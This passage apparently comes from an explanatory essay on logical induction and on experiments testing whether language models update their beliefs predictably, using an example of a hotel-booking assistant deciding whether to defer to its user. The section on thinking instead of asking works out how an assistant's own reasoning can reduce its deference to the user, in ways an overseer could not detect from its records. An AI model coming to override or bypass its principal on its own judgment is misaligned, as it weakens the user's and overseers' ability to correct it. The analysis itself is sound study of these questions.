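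Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the best tour starts in the north. It thinks a night of calculation has a 75% chance of settling the question and will otherwise leave its belief at 60%. It then expects to end the night sure of the north with probability 0.45, sure of the south with probability 0.30, and undecided with probability 0.25. Its expected belief remains 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.6, while its expected variance falls from 0.24 to 0.06.

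### Why a steady average is not enough

A reasoner can expect no net change in its belief and still have reason not to trust its later self. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that is evenly split about φ and is sure that its later self will work out the answer but "react insanely", believing φ if it is false and disbelieving it if it is true. Its expected later belief is one half, the same as its present belief, but it clearly should not rely on that later belief.

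The table compares four later selves of an assistant that is now evenly split.

| What the later self does | Its two possible beliefs in φ | Average | Chance that φ is true when it holds the higher belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Follows a hint that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Counts the same hint twice | 0.94 or 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
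| Works out the answer and believes the opposite | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

All four later selves have a steady average, but the assistant should trust only one that works out the answer or counts the hint once. A later self that counts the hint twice will be 94% sure when it should be 80% sure. Its expected variance is 0.055, but its expected squared error is 0.18. The self-trust theorem excludes this, because if the later self is more than 90% sure of φ, the chance that φ is true must be at least about 90%.

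The theorem excludes such faults only from the calculation that defines the inductor. The later prices in the theorem are those the program would produce if it ran correctly. An inductor running on a computer that might fail would still have Neth's reasons to doubt the prices that computer will produce.

### Why the threshold has to be soft

The self-trust theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Let φ be the sentence "on day m, my price will be below 50 cents", a relative of the paradoxical "this sentence is false". If φ's price that day is 50 cents or more, φ is false. A good reasoner that learned the exact price in advance would then give φ a probability of zero, although its later self will give it at least one half. It should disagree with its later self because the later self could not use the exact price as information when setting it.

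The softened indicator s shows only roughly whether the later price is above p. It is 0 for prices up to p, then rises in a straight line to 1 at a small distance above p. That distance may shrink from day to day, as long as an efficient program can compute it.

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the price of the paradoxical sentence φ tends to 50 cents. If the price were clearly lower, traders would buy, because the share would pay out, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The inductor gives φ a very low probability if it supposes that the later price will be exactly 50 cents. If it supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about one half, which agrees with the later price.

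A person who dislikes being predictable could create the same situation. Suppose Alice will want the quiet room only if, tomorrow morning, her assistant is less than 80% sure that she will. If the assistant can deduce this about her, and faces such questions day after day, its belief will settle near 80%. Thinking longer before the morning won't bring it closer to certainty, because a belief clearly above 80% would make her not want the room, and one clearly below would make her want it.

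### No promise about any particular day

All four theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. Someone could replace an inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the inductor would still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. The assistant that underprices its tours by 10 cents could also do so for a thousand days, as long as it eventually stopped.

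A designer also cannot calculate in general how long to wait for a theorem's price to approach $1. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. One could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price is ever at or below some level after the day computed for it. One of the two searches would have to succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never tends to $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence, so no program can compute these days for every theorem.

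The algorithm also needs enormous computation, and its user cannot focus it on a particular question. An assistant that had to book tonight could not direct it to questions about trains. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and do not intend the algorithm for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimates of the computation such a reasoner would need for a given task.

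Some limits apply to any computable method. We might want a reasoner to become certain of a general statement, such as "this program never prints a 3", once it has seen every instance. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can guarantee this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) discusses results on the limits of computable inductive logics.

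*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts the inductor, which gives more weight to methods that have done well so far, with estimates based on explicit arguments about the quantity being estimated. It builds on the idea that one should presume two expressions are independent until an argument shows otherwise. For the tour, an estimate based on arguments would depend on reasons found in the timetables, not on how earlier tours turned out.

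Theorists still refer to logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how a bounded agent should revise its confidence while still looking for proofs. The survey's example is a program that must predict whether another program will cooperate. A proof search with a fixed limit on computation can only succeed or fail, but a logical inductor can assign an intermediate probability.

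### Agents that also have to choose

A logical inductor forms beliefs but makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory for agents that face a series of choices. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a very remote binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is to take the 0.6.

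Their agent chooses an option each time and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendations, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the promises by an ever larger total.

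In a repeated version of the π example, the certain reward varies. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises exactly that amount. This promise always holds, so the agent's estimate must rise to at least that level. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly less than one half. In tests, the reward from following them averages one half, so the agent's estimate must also rise to at least one half. Since the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it has to learn to take the digit when the certain reward is below one half and to take the certain reward when that reward is above one half.

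The theory also covers choices that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical facts would know which option it would choose, and would then prefer the other. An agent that meets the two conditions can learn to choose the first option.

Oesterheld and colleagues also promise good behaviour only in the limit. They argue that no theory could tell an agent the best way to use ten hours of computing on any problem it might meet, so an agent need not treat the odds as even on its first bet about π.

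Under the testing rule, an assistant that has learned to consult Alice would still have to act without her again and again, though possibly at ever longer intervals, if some hypothesis kept predicting better results from doing so. These tests would be tolerable for hotel bookings, but a single test of an irreversible action could do lasting damage.

### Thinking instead of asking

The following application to deference is inferred from these theories, not part of them. Suppose booking the northern hotel is worth 10 to Alice if the best tour starts in the north and −10 if it doesn't, and not booking is worth 0. The assistant is 60% sure that the best tour starts in the north. Alice has made the tour before and knows where it starts.

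If the assistant books without her, the expected value is 2, and if it lets her decide, the expected value is 6, so the value of deferring, Δ, is 4. A night of calculation with a 75% chance of settling the question would raise the value of booking without her to 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. The calculation is therefore worth 3 to the assistant, and the expected Δ afterwards is 1. Thinking has the same effect here as the free hotel reviews had in the off-switch game.

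If asking Alice lowers the payoff by 1.5, asking now is worth 4.5, while thinking first and asking only if the question remains open is worth about 5.6. The assistant would go from always asking her to asking a quarter of the time. An overseer with a complete record of the assistant's observations could not explain the change from that record, or prevent it by restricting the assistant's access to data.

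Thinking may also make the assistant more reliable than the person it serves. Suppose Alice has not made the tour and would answer from a hunch that is right 80% of the time. Letting her decide is then worth 4, and Δ is 2. If the night's calculation settles the question, Δ falls to −2 whatever the answer is. The same could happen with questions about what Alice would endorse after long reflection, since she can report only what she thinks now. An assistant that expected to finish that reflection before she did would expect her present opinion to lose its value as a guide.

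One limit on thinking is that it can settle only what follows from the facts the assistant already has, which leaves Alice with something to add. Her booking record doesn't show whether she chose cheap rooms to save money or to keep her employer's bills low, and no amount of reasoning about the record will settle it. If the available axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The assistant can't expect thinking to make it certain about such questions, so Alice's answer keeps its value.

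The other limit is that the theorems don't guarantee a date by which thinking will settle a question, so a forecast that it will do so by tomorrow has to come from experience with similar calculations. An assistant that had planned hundreds of tours could have good grounds for its 75%, but it would have much weaker grounds for a similar figure about a single question on Alice's considered values, because it would have few finished cases for comparison.

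The assistant can also calculate correctly and still be wrong about what Alice would prefer, if it has left out something she values, as the booking robot left out the walk to the station. She may have forgotten to mention that she can't sleep on trains. The assistant would not discover this by thinking longer about the timetables, but Alice might notice the mistake as soon as she saw a night train on the itinerary.

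## Language models tested for predictable changes of belief

An assistant that Alice could use today would probably run on a large language model, a system trained first to predict text and then to be helpful. Developers do not program such a model to conditionalize, so only experiments can show whether its expected later belief equals its present one, the condition that most of the earlier forecasts rely on.

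### A test that needs no right answers

A researcher can test this condition without knowing the correct answer to any question. The method is to record a model's belief before and after it reasons or sees evidence, repeat this for many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant

If beliefs follow a martingale, the starting belief does not predict the direction of the change, and the slope is zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which researchers call entrenchment. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, which is a sign of over-reaction to evidence.

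Suppose a booking assistant has two groups of customers. It starts out 80% sure that each customer in the first group prefers quiet and 20% sure that each customer in the second group does. These figures match the true shares in the two groups. It asks each customer one question, and the answers are right 80% of the time.

| How the assistant treats an answer | Average later belief, first group | Average later belief, second group | Slope |
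|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalizes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gives it half its proper weight | 0.82 | 0.18 | +0.06 |
| Ignores half of the answers that go against its belief | 0.85 | 0.15 | +0.16 |
| Counts it twice | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| Ignores it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row shows that a slope of zero does not prove learning, because an assistant whose beliefs never change also has a slope of zero.

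A nonzero slope can also be misleading. The martingale property holds under the learner's own probabilities, but the fitted line averages over what customers actually say. Suppose the assistant conditionalizes perfectly but starts with beliefs about the same two groups that are too moderate, at 60% and 40%. Its average belief about the first group rises to 0.67, because more of these customers say "quiet" than it expected, and the slope is +0.70. If its starting beliefs were too extreme, the slope would be negative. The test therefore measures the starting beliefs and the updating together.

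### Reasoning that favours the starting belief

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. The models worked on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

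With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, kind of question and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over several. If the slope stayed at 0.103 for five steps and beliefs of 50% didn't change, a belief of 60% would rise to about 66% on average.

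Between steps, the models did more reasoning but received no new evidence. The closest theoretical standard is therefore the rule that a logical inductor expects no net change in its beliefs. That rule holds only in the long run.

Instructions made little difference on average. The average slope was 0.082 when a prompt told models to argue only for their existing belief, 0.072 when a prompt urged them to doubt themselves, and 0.075 with neither prompt. The three negative slopes all came from paper decisions under the prompt to argue for the existing belief, although that prompt should have raised the slope. DeepSeek R1 was the least prone to entrenchment.

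He and colleagues also found that debate reduced entrenchment overall. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero. But for paper decisions, the slope was larger with debate than with step-by-step reasoning in 13 of the 18 comparisons.

To see whether entrenchment harms accuracy, He and colleagues compared the size of the slope with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In step-by-step forecasting, the score was slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. They did not establish the same link for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are themselves noisy.

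He and colleagues treat entrenchment as a cause of the lost accuracy. That may be right, but poor starting beliefs would produce the same correlation, since they move the slope away from zero and also make forecasts worse.

It is also unclear whose beliefs the test measured. The prompt asked the judge for its own probability as an independent observer, including once before it had read any of the reasoning. He and colleagues chose this method because models' own confidence figures are often unreliable, and because users see only what a model writes. Two human raters' probabilities correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. The slopes are therefore good evidence of how a model's reasoning would sway a reader, but weaker evidence of how the model's own beliefs change.

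### Drift over a model's own answers

In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested the martingale property on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They found violations in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues describe this result and ask whether it also holds for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

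Researchers told a model to answer the same question many times in one long list, drawing each answer independently from its own probabilities. Each answer was a single letter, so they could compute the model's exact probabilities for the next answer without a judge. They defined drift as the distance between those probabilities and the model's average probabilities for an answer several places later in the list.

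This average is taken over answers the model generates, weighted by the probability it gives each one. Timid or extreme starting beliefs therefore cannot produce drift, although they can produce a slope in the first test. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would show no drift, because its own random draws are not evidence about the question.

On a commonsense question, the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

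Kim and colleagues tested two remedies. First, they put a few "seed" answers in the prompt, which the model had given earlier when asked the question normally. Second, they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities match its own later ones. This trains the model to follow the old advice that anyone who can foresee a change of belief should make it now. Both remedies reduced drift on all three sets of questions, and combining them worked best. The size of the reductions is shown only in graphs, without exact numbers.

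The other results show why less drift is not enough. The table gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B on the commonsense questions. The calibration gap is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Long list, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Long list, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
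| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the model's probabilities stabilised, but its most probable answers were much less accurate than its ordinary ones. Using five seeds reduced the drift and restored the accuracy, but the calibration gap grew. Adding fine-tuning brought the gap below that of an ordinary answer, as it did on the other two sets of questions. On one of those two sets, however, seeds alone gave a smaller gap. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift makes a model self-consistent but does not guarantee that its confidence is justified.

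### Over-reaction to new data

The models in both of those studies could react only to their own output. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that receive new data. In one task, a model looks for the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, it proposes five experiments and gets their results from a stored table.

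The study tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A judge model read their reasoning in each round and estimated how likely each option, such as a particular solvent, was to belong to the best combination. Akke and colleagues then applied the slope test to these estimates, along with Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares the movement in beliefs to the fall in uncertainty.

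Both tests pointed to over-reaction. In every round the slope was negative, and beliefs moved further than the fall in uncertainty justified. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones. The pattern was similar whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and trees.

Akke and colleagues had to deal with a flaw in both tests first. Suppose the judge reads a belief of 0.80 as 0.90 by mistake and reads it correctly in the next round. The belief seems to start high and then fall, although nothing has changed. Random reading errors of this kind give even a perfect updater a negative slope:

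slope = −(variance of the errors) ÷ (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors)

The true starting beliefs for the two groups of hotel customers have a variance of 0.09. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01), a perfect assistant would have a slope of −0.10. The errors also add twice their variance, 0.02, to the squared movement at each step. An assistant that asks one question should show a squared movement of about 0.042, so the errors would increase it by almost half.

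Akke and colleagues corrected the slope by using the reading from one round earlier in place of the starting belief, because an error in that earlier reading has no effect on the change they were trying to predict. In the movement test, a single false reading makes a belief seem to jump and then jump back, so they estimated the noise from these reversals and subtracted it. Real over-reaction can also cause a jump and a reversal, so this correction may hide some of what the test is meant to detect.

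They checked both corrections on a simulated agent that updates perfectly, adding noise to its beliefs.

| Test | Perfect agent, uncorrected | Perfect agent, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Movement minus fall in uncertainty | +0.024 | −0.001 |

Neither corrected figure differs significantly from zero. The over-reaction in the real models remained after the same corrections. Independent reading errors also cannot explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because such errors lower the slope.

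The two studies reached opposite results, but they tested different situations. Akke and colleagues suggest that a model that only thinks for longer may become more convinced of its first opinion, while a model that receives a few noisy results may overreact to them. This interpretation fits the evidence, but the studies also used different models, tasks and judges, so the arrival of data may not fully explain the contrast.

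The over-reaction is also in some doubt. The corrections assume that the judge's errors average zero and are independent from one round to the next. If the judge exaggerated every leaning, its errors would not average zero, and a model that updated correctly would appear to over-react. Akke and colleagues found the estimated beliefs clearly overconfident and could not tell whether the models or the judge were responsible. Models that began with overconfident beliefs would also produce a negative slope, even if they updated perfectly.

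### What models write and what they do

Akke and colleagues therefore also estimated beliefs from the models' choices. For example, if four of a model's five proposed experiments used the same solvent, they inferred that the model favoured it. These estimates correlated with the judge's at 0.76 and showed the same over-reaction, which makes it less likely that emphatic wording alone caused the result. But choices are an imperfect guide to belief, because a careful chemist might test one solvent today and another tomorrow to compare them, and this method would count the switch as a change of mind.

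The models' plans to gather information matched their behaviour less well. The models wrote about exploring in 92% of the reasoning texts, and they usually then selected at least one of the options they had named for exploration. But when they stated a stronger intention to explore, they did not choose more unusual experiments or experiments further from those already done. They kept choosing combinations close to the ones listed in their prompt. An explicit instruction to consider reducing uncertainty changed none of the measures of exploration.

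The models explored more when they could use a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each option, and even more when the researchers also removed the list of past results from the prompt. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intend to find informative experiments but lack the ability. An assistant with the same weakness might write that it should find out what else matters to Alice, but then ask her another question about noise.

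In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the related decision of when to stop gathering evidence. Their agents play visual games in which a simulator can compute the exact posterior after every step. In one game, an object is under one of four cups. The agent can lift one cup at a time and may answer whenever it likes. Once it has ruled out two cups, a guess has a 50% chance of being right, but lifting either remaining cup will reveal where the object is. An agent that can forecast this has a good reason to lift another cup before answering.

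Before each action, the agents wrote down which answers they still considered possible. Sin and colleagues looked at turns when the evidence was insufficient and the agent's list still contained several answers. Before training, the agents committed to an answer on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the set of games. They often wrote that the question was open and then guessed.

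The researchers then trained the agents by comparing each action with the choice of a teacher program that uses the exact posterior and looks ahead. The reward depends on the evidence the agent has, so a lucky guess scores as badly as an unlucky one. After training, the agents committed on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding what the agent wrote about its beliefs. The table gives the share of correct answers for one model with 4 billion parameters on three test sets. The first set contains new games of the kinds used in training, and the other two contain tasks the agents had never seen.

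| Reward in training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Written belief only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Written belief and action | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |

Rewarding only the written belief did not help, and on the unfamiliar tasks the agent did worse than with no training. On this evidence, an overseer who wants an agent to act well on its uncertainty would do better to train its actions than its written beliefs.

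Sin and colleagues conclude that the trained agents learned to act on their own beliefs. Their figures support this for turns on which the written list contains several answers, but suggest something more complicated when it contains only one. In the familiar games, the same 4-billion-parameter model, after its full training on actions alone, answered on 66% of single-answer turns when the evidence left one answer, but on only 32% when the evidence left several. The list named one answer in both cases, so the agent's choice must have depended on something the list did not show.

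The agents did better after training because they took more steps before answering, not because they got better at predicting which step would teach them most. In the familiar games, they chose one of the teacher's preferred actions in 37% of situations before training and 40% after. In Pro-Worlds, they did so in 52% before and 53% after. Each step brought in about as much evidence as before.

Choosing between another cup and an answer is like choosing between asking Alice and booking a room, except that no person in these games can veto the answer or switch the agent off. The results show that training can teach an agent to wait for evidence, but they don't test whether it can teach an agent to let someone else decide.

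### Models that infer preferences or forecast their own confidence

An earlier study by Qiu and co-authors, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), comes closer to the hotel case. He and colleagues report that it found models did not update their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds of interaction as the Bayesian framework predicts. Training the models to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner improved them. The study is evidence about how models learn preferences, but it does not show what they expect to learn.

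No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model can forecast how sure it will be about a person's preferences after seeing new evidence. The slope and movement tests do not measure this, because they compare beliefs that a model has already expressed. A model could pass both without ever representing its own later beliefs. Passing would also not show that the model defers to people, since two assistants could have identical records of belief while one consults Alice before every booking and the other never does.

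A direct test could use the numbers from the hotel example. A researcher would tell the assistant how likely Alice is to prefer quiet and how reliable her answers are. Before she answers, the assistant should forecast the two beliefs it might hold afterward, about 94% and 50%, and the chance of each. The researcher could then compare this forecast with the beliefs the assistant reports after real answers from many customers.

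The second part of the test would look at what the assistant does. In the first hotel case from the off-switch game, suppose a question costs 2. The assistant should ask Alice if no reviews are available, but if it can read free reviews before it has to book, it should wait for them and decide alone. An assistant that asked in the first situation and waited in the second would be acting as though it expected to become more certain. The researcher would need to vary the costs and the quality of the reviews to rule out a simpler habit, such as always reading whatever is free. Asking the assistant to explain its choice would not be enough, because the untrained agents in the cup game wrote sensible things about their uncertainty and then guessed.
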